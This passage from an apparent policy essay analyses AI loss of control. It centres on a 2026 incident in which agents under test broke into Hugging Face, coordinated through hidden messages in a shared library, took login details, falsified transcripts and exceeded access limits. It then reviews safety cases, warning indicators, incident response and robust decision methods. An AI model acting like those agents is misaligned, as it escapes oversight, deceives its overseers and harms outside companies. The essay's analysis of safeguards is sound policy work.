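| The Gurkhas win | 21% | 38% |
| Stalemate, no peace settlement | 32% | 48% |
| Stalemate, then a peace settlement | 12% | 27% |

The British won, but people who were told a false ending also thought that ending looked more likely in retrospect. When Fischhoff asked people to answer as they would have without knowing the ending, they couldn't set it aside. Being told an ending also changed which facts they considered relevant.

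The alarm on 27 June may not have seemed very strange to the person on call, who saw agents misusing a software library during a hacking test. It looks like an obvious warning now, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) lists it among several that the company missed or failed to act on. But if staff had also dealt with 99 similar alarms that summer that came to nothing, someone who read only about this one would think they were careless. An investigator would need to know about the other alarms to judge the staff fairly, and OpenAI has not published that information.

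A team at OpenAI saw the messages and the unauthorised internet access in late May, but this information never reached the people in charge of the response in July. That was clearly a failure even without hindsight about Hugging Face, because the agents were already breaking limits that OpenAI had set for them.

Fischhoff and Paul Slovic later found that people were less prone to this bias if they first explained how things could have gone differently. An investigator could write a version of July with the same warning signs, in which the agents submitted their flags on the 9th and nobody outside OpenAI ever heard of them.

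The bias also affects claims about safeguards. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in. But OpenAI had already used the incident to get better at spotting this kind of behaviour, so a fairer test would use incidents it hasn't studied.

### What a contained incident can show

This incident was not a loss of control by Bengio and colleagues' definition, because people regained control within weeks with manageable effort and expense. It arguably was one under the EU's looser wording, at least for a while.

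The break-in is good evidence about the early steps of a takeover but poor evidence about the later ones. The invented pathway of escape, copying and surviving shutdown had a 4% chance overall. Someone who accepted that figure should now raise the chance of escape from 50% to nearly 100%, which roughly doubles the total to 8%. The chances of the other two steps would hardly change, because the agents don't seem to have tried to copy themselves to outside servers and weren't trying to prevent a shutdown. Even so, OpenAI took until 25 July to stop all training and use of the main model, and four days later it found another version from the same family still running.

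The incident weakens one reason not to worry about longer operations. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues noted that agents lost track of their progress on long tasks. In July, some agents got around this by writing up their findings for other agents that could keep running longer. The agent that started the main message board handed its research to a newcomer working on the same task, and the newcomer then organised hundreds of others. However, the agents sometimes overwrote each other's work or ignored requests to wait.

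Investigators can study an incident only if it leaves them in control and with usable records. If the agents had wanted to deceive people rather than a scorer, they would have had every reason to use the same technique to falsify the evidence, and the transcripts might now be false. The incidents that people manage to investigate will therefore tend to involve agents that weren't trying to escape notice, which are less dangerous than those that were.

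It isn't clear how much people did to end this incident. At about 1:30 a.m. on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all 11 that the investigators' AI model had identified as the attack's main coordinators. This was about nine hours after agents first ran their own commands on Hugging Face's servers, and a day before Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents. METR thinks an outside process probably shut down the agents that stopped together, but it doesn't know what that process was or whether the agents would otherwise have achieved their goals.

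## How can people act on a danger whose path is unknown?

After agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI's staff could not know whose systems the next group would attack, or how. They could still disconnect the agents from the internet. People can often act on an uncertain danger by removing something it would need on any path. They can also require developers to argue that a system is safe, watch for warning signs and rehearse a response, or choose policies that would do tolerably well in very different futures. All of these take some knowledge of how things might go wrong, but much less than tracing the path in advance would.

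### Removing what many pathways need

In October 2026 OpenAI announced that it would train its most advanced models without access to the live internet, using stored copies of web pages and simulated websites. Anthropic had begun to restrict its newest models two weeks earlier. An agent with no connection can't break into an outside company, whether it is looking for answers, a scorer's code or spare computers. The measure therefore makes sense even though investigators never fully settled why the July agents attacked. Because the barrier could fail, OpenAI has teams of its strongest models try to reach the internet from inside (*Managing frontier AI risk*, 2026).

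Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) made the general argument for such limits in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, a report from Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception. They think policymakers can't yet use the alternative, which is to work out which abilities an AI would need to escape human control and stop before any system has them. Researchers disagree about which abilities matter (whether the AI would have to copy itself, for example) and how much of each would be dangerous. They also have no agreed way to judge a system whose moderate abilities become dangerous in combination.

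The Playbook therefore concentrates on three things that people outside the system decide: its deployment context, affordances and permissions. The deployment context is the task and the setting. An AI that transcribes an army's old documents is less worrying than one that helps to choose its targets. Affordances are the resources through which a system can affect the world, such as an email account or a way to rent computers. Permissions are the actions it may take with them. An assistant with access to a social media site, for example, might be allowed to read posts but not publish them. Stix and colleagues want people to grant only what the task requires, which computer security staff call the principle of least privilege. They would refuse some uses, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, whatever the benefits.

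Limiting an agent's permissions can block unwanted actions that training fails to prevent. In one example, OpenAI's Operator agent bought something after its user had asked it only to find the cheapest option. OpenAI had trained it to ask before buying, but training only makes asking more likely. A payment system that rejected every order the user hadn't confirmed would have stopped the purchase, whatever the agent's reasons.

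The Playbook also distinguishes three degrees of lost control. A deviation, like Operator's purchase, does limited harm and is easy to contain. A bounded loss of control does great damage, but people can still contain it, perhaps with great effort. A strict loss of control is permanent and affects all of humanity, as extinction would. Stix and colleagues put the boundary between the first two at about $1.4 billion of damage, a figure from an American government assessment of national threats, adjusted for inflation. They reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios of lost control, but only 12 described the outcome concretely enough to estimate the damage. Eight of these were bounded and four were strict.

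The degrees help officials decide how much protection a particular use deserves, but they leave out some of the cases in dispute. Stix and colleagues meant to measure severity and persistence separately but used the same estimate of economic damage for both. A scenario in which people permanently lost control of AI but stayed rich would therefore look mild. They also excluded gradual disempowerment as too uncertain, so their scheme doesn't cover the insurer that slowly hands its decisions to AI. Limits on access would do little to protect the insurer anyway, because its managers choose to grant more access every year.

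Stix and colleagues expect the limits on AI to weaken. Limits make an AI less valuable, so companies and armies will have reasons to relax them, and a very capable system might persuade people to do so or find a way around them. They think society will probably reach a "state of vulnerability", in which some AI has the means to cause a loss of control and needs only a trigger. They say aligning AI wouldn't remove the danger, because an ordinary malfunction could be the trigger. They map several futures from that point and find that most lead to a loss of control. But these futures may not be equally likely, so counting them doesn't show how probable a loss of control is. For the same reason, Sotala's 48 combinations couldn't give the total risk.

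To choose good limits, a company has to know what different pathways have in common. For example, disconnecting a training cluster from the internet protects against every break-in that needs a connection, including those nobody has imagined, but it doesn't stop an AI from doing harm through the job people gave it, such as advising a minister.

### Making developers argue for safety

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Other dangerous industries have used safety cases for decades. After explosions and fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea killed 167 people in 1988, Britain required offshore operators to submit a safety case for each installation.

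If critics bear the burden of proof, a company may go ahead until somebody names a convincing path to disaster. A safety case shifts that burden to developers. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) says they should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. When neither side can say what a new model will do, the company would therefore have to wait, and Jacob Coxon's difficulty in conveying specific scenarios would no longer count in its favour.

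OpenAI moved some way towards the second rule in September 2026. Its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage at which a model practises tasks and earns rewards. The company treats a full safety case as a "north star" and accepts that it can't yet make one as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

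*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, gives the most detailed account of the procedure. The documentation has to cover how the company trains the model to behave, contains it and monitors it. A colleague then writes a dissent report, identifying weaknesses in the argument and independently estimating the risk, and the training team has to respond. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. The company must also have a plan ready for pausing every affected run at once if somebody finds a new problem that could undermine the argument, such as a security flaw.

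These rules cover only one stage of a model's life, and The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that they don't apply to later use inside the company or by customers. The outside commentator thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, wasn't sure the plan would be enough but thought it would put the field "miles ahead" if OpenAI fully carried it out.

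People who write safety cases usually want to find that the system is safe, a known weakness that the dissent report addresses. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. Its safety case should have exposed the danger of fuel reaching a hot pipe, but an official review led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people who prepared the case had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe.

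In October 2025, Anthropic published a pilot report, close to a safety case, on the risk that its model Claude Opus 4 would sabotage people's work in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe. The company examined possible pathways one at a time, such as the model deliberately doing poor safety research, planting hidden behaviour in its successors, or copying itself outside the company. Anthropic concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible. METR reviewed the report and agreed with this conclusion, though not with every argument for it.

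Critics can challenge a particular step in such a report, which they can't do with a bare assurance. But a low total for the listed pathways implies nothing about unlisted ones. Suppose OpenAI had written a safety case in June 2026 arguing that agents under test couldn't work together because no agent could connect to another. Its evidence about the connections could have been sound and its conclusion still wrong, because the agents left each other messages in a shared software library.

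Some arguments also cover pathways nobody has listed. Anthropic was moderately confident that Claude Opus 4 had no consistent dangerous goals and lacked the ability to carry out complex sabotage without getting caught. If either claim is true, most pathways are blocked, including ones nobody has thought of. Physical limits can support the same kind of argument. If a model's weights fill 1,000 gigabytes and the outgoing cable carries one gigabyte a day, sending a full copy takes nearly three years, whatever software flaw the model exploits. But that limit doesn't prevent an employee from carrying the weights out on a hard drive.

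A claim that a model lacks some ability depends on the tests behind it, and tests can miss things. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built for long tasks that failed in new ways during limited internal use, which the company's existing tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from these failures, began monitoring whole sequences of actions, and then restored limited access. This is a sensible way to add to the list of known pathways, as long as people can recover from the first failure of each kind.

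OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) allows for unknown pathways in principle. It defines "High" capability as able to amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and "Critical" capability as able to introduce unprecedented ones. But OpenAI's criteria for prioritising risks include being plausible and measurable, and nobody can measure a pathway that nobody has thought of. In April 2025 the company placed long-range autonomy, self-replication and the undermining of safeguards, which are among the abilities most relevant to a loss of control, in a group that did not yet meet its criteria for full tracking.

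### Watching for signs and rehearsing a response

An intelligence officer may not know where an enemy will attack, but she can list things the enemy would have to do first, such as moving fuel and calling up reserves. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, apply this method to AI for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. They propose seven indicators:

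- Covertly pursuing goals that conflict with the operator's
- Manipulating people, or coordinating with other AI systems to get round human control
- Creating false beliefs in people
- Avoiding shutdown, correction or replacement
- Acquiring resources without permission
- Competently pursuing a goal that fitted the training but not the new situation
- Drifting away from safe behaviour over time

They call documented evidence of one of these an indication. They grade the overall situation from level 0, where there are no signs, to level 5, where the means of control are fundamentally compromised and corrections don't work. Level 1 covers signs that appear only in research or controlled tests. At level 4, incidents are widespread in ordinary use, three or more indicators occur together in a single case, and there is measurable harm and evidence of strategic concealment.

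The July break-in shows how hard the grading can be. The agents coordinated with each other, took login details and falsified some of their transcripts. That is at least three indicators at once, and the break-in harmed a real company, so it sounds like level 4. But the agents were in a test, which sounds like level 1, and nobody had released the main model to the public. An official who had promised to act at level 3 would have had to argue about the definition before acting.

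The indicators may also be too common to serve as a warning. By February 2026, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues had found evidence of all seven. In September, OpenAI and Anthropic were looking into tens of thousands of incidents, which varied in severity and included failed attempts, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security*. A sign is evidence of danger only if it is more common in dangerous systems than in harmless ones. Suppose an analyst thinks a system has a 5% chance of being dangerous, and that 90% of dangerous systems deceive their testers. If 60% of harmless systems also deceive their testers, catching this one doing so raises her estimate only to about 7%. If just 3% of harmless systems do, it raises her estimate to about 61%.

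So the choice of indicators depends on a theory of what comes before a loss of control. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues expect it to emerge gradually, as AI systems gain influence over society, the economy and people's decisions. Yet most of their indicators are signs of a system misbehaving. The insurer's claims system could take over every decision without deceiving anyone or resisting shutdown. Noticing that kind of loss would require monitoring the people as well, for example by counting how many employees could still assess a claim themselves.

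Planning a response requires even less knowledge of the path. A fire brigade trains without knowing which building will burn or what will start the fire. Similarly, a 2025 RAND report on emergency preparedness, by Elika Somani and co-authors, defines loss of control by its result, as a situation in which "human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI", with unintended and possibly catastrophic consequences (quoted in Stix and colleagues). Officials can plan for that situation without agreeing on how it would begin.

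American agencies took the same approach on 16 October 2026, when they published ten voluntary practices for companies that train and test advanced AI. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the agencies define an "SI control incident" as one in which AI agents take significant actions that nobody instructed, and so compromise the operator's limits or oversight. (SI stands for "super intelligence", the executive branch's current term for "artificial intelligence".) ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that the agencies adapted established guidance on cybersecurity incidents.

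Some of the practices are meant to reveal a path that nobody expected. Companies should plant decoys that show when an agent has gone somewhere it shouldn't. They should decide beforehand when to shut agents down, including when a monitor fails or somebody tampers with it. They should also preserve the model and its surroundings for investigators, and check that the monitors and shutdown controls work before restarting anything.

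The agent escape at OpenAI on 20 September shows why safeguards need checking. The alarm worked, but Tom's Hardware reports that the automatic shut-off failed, so engineers had to stop the run by hand. A drill could have found that fault without anyone predicting how an agent would get out. Slow reporting is another weakness people can fix in advance. OpenAI took 84 days to tell the Australian agency that delivers Medicare about a breach of one of the agency's websites by agents.

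A response plan still relies on assumptions about the danger. It assumes that somebody will notice the danger in time, know which machines to switch off and have the authority to do it, and that the AI will not have prepared for that response. If control is lost gradually, there may never be a moment when anyone would call for help.

### Choosing policies for several futures

Robert Lempert and other researchers at RAND developed robust decision-making for problems in which people can't agree on how likely each future is. An analyst who makes a forecast and picks the best policy for it may choose badly if the forecast is wrong. In robust decision-making, she instead starts with a policy, tests it against many possible futures and looks for the ones where it fails. She then revises or replaces the policy until she has one that does tolerably well in most of the futures tested.

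In the 2000s the researchers tried this with the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, which supplies water in southern California. They tested its long-term plan in hundreds of simulated futures. The plan did badly mainly when three things happened together: rainfall dropped sharply, climate change reduced imported water more than expected, and less rain soaked into the ground. Managers could then consider additions to the plan and watch for those conditions without predicting rainfall in 2030.

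An example with invented numbers shows how the method differs from calculating an expected value. Each figure is the total harm from a policy in one future, including the policy's own costs, so lower is better.

| Policy | AI is easy to control | AI resists control | People hand control over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on as now | 0 | 100 | 60 |
| Limit access and rehearse shutdowns | 8 | 40 | 45 |
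| Halt development for a long time | 30 | 35 | 35 |

An analyst can find each policy's expected harm by multiplying its harm in each future by the probability of that future and adding the results. If she gives the first future 90% and the others 5% each, carrying on has an expected harm of 8, the limits about 11 and the halt about 31. If she gives the first future 60% and the others 20% each, the limits have the lowest expected harm, about 22, and the other two policies have 32 each.

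She could avoid choosing any probabilities by comparing regrets. A policy's regret in a given future is how much worse it does than the best policy for that future. If AI resists control, the halt is best at 35, so carrying on has a regret of 65 and the limits have a regret of 5. Across all three futures, the largest regret is 65 for carrying on, 30 for the halt and 10 for the limits. If she wants to keep her largest regret small, she would choose the limits.

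The two methods can work together. If the two bad futures are equally likely, the limits have the lowest expected harm whenever the combined chance of those futures is between about 18% and 75%. A legislator who is confident the risk falls in that range doesn't have to decide whether it is 30% or 50%. If her estimates run from 0.12% to 20%, she can't tell whether the risk is above 18%, but comparing regrets gives her a reason to choose the limits without picking a number within her range.

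If AI turns out to be easy to control, she will have given up 8 units for protection she didn't need. If she has good evidence that this future is 90% likely, carrying on has the higher expected value, and it would be a mistake to ignore that probability. The robust choice is justified only to the extent that she has good reason to think the probabilities are unreliable.

The table also depends on a lot of knowledge about pathways. If a resisting AI could get round most of the limits, so that the limits reduced the harm only from 100 to 80, their largest regret would rise to 45 and the halt would become the best choice by this measure. Leaving out a possible future can also change the result. If careless developers in another country would overtake everyone during a halt, the analyst needs a fourth column, in which the halt might do 90 units of harm and the other policies 50. The largest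 regret for the halt would then be 40 instead of 30.

The water agency's analysts could calculate such figures from models of rivers and rainfall, but nobody has comparable models for AI. Jackson and colleagues observe that most work on catastrophic AI scenarios is still qualitative, with few systematic ways to compare how important different scenarios are. They say this makes the work hard for policymakers to use when choosing between safeguards. Until that changes, a table like this is mainly useful for finding out which numbers the choice depends on.

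### Where would precaution stop?

Critics can object that if people may call for precautions without naming a path, they have no way to know when to stop. A company that has disconnected its models could also ban phones from the building, then keep its researchers out, then stop training altogether, and at each step someone could say that another path might remain. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made a related objection to strong versions of the precautionary principle in *Laws of Fear* (2005), arguing that precautions carry risks of their own, so a rule against taking any unproven risk forbids the precautions too. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues argue that even a 5% chance of the worst case should make loss of control a national priority, but that figure doesn't help anyone decide which measures to take or how many are enough.

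People can also put effort in the wrong place. Before OpenAI disconnected its training from the internet, Steven Adler, a former researcher at the company, told Fortune that cutting AI data centres off from the internet would effectively mean moving the research teams into them. He doubted that the gain in safety would justify the burden for a company acting alone. An anonymous security engineer at OpenAI wrote in September that nearly every post he made drew five to ten comments about securing the test environments or simply unplugging the models. He thought the commenters didn't understand the work, in which thousands of researchers build and change training environments that need many different tools. The next month, OpenAI announced that it would train without the live internet. The commenters were right that this was possible, but it wasn't simple, because the company first had to build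 a large store of web pages for the models to use.

Knowing a pathway doesn't prevent misdirected effort either. After the September 2001 hijackings, airlines fitted cockpit doors that nobody could force open from the cabin. In 2015, a Germanwings co-pilot locked his captain out and flew the aircraft into a mountain, killing all 150 people on board. The doors blocked a known path but made another one easier, though that doesn't make them a mistake.

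Defenders of general precautions can limit which ones they support without tracing a path. They can favor measures that remove something several quite different pathways need, such as disconnecting a training cluster, over narrow ones such as banning one suspicious phrase. They can also prefer measures that are worthwhile for other reasons. Least privilege protects a company against thieves, software faults and careless employees, so it is partly justified even if no AI ever resists control. A long halt to development has far fewer such benefits, so its supporters need stronger evidence about the danger.

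A precaution can also have a clear boundary if it forbids something specific. Jackson and colleagues describe how treaties ban chemical weapons, biological weapons and landmines outright, on the grounds that some risks are intolerable and people shouldn't try to manage them. A rule that no AI may directly control nuclear weapons would be similar. Officials could tell whether a country had followed it, and it wouldn't gradually lead to a ban on chatbots.

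Measures that slow development down have to be limited by a condition for ending them. OpenAI has proposed one, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted news summary. Developers would agree on a series of capability thresholds, and each developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before crossing the next one. The first check would concern how well people can monitor a model. The proposal doesn't yet say where the first threshold lies or what would count as passing. Developers and regulators would have to settle both beforehand. Otherwise, a regulator could keep blocking a system by pointing to yet another unlisted pathway, or a company could set a test it was sure to pass.
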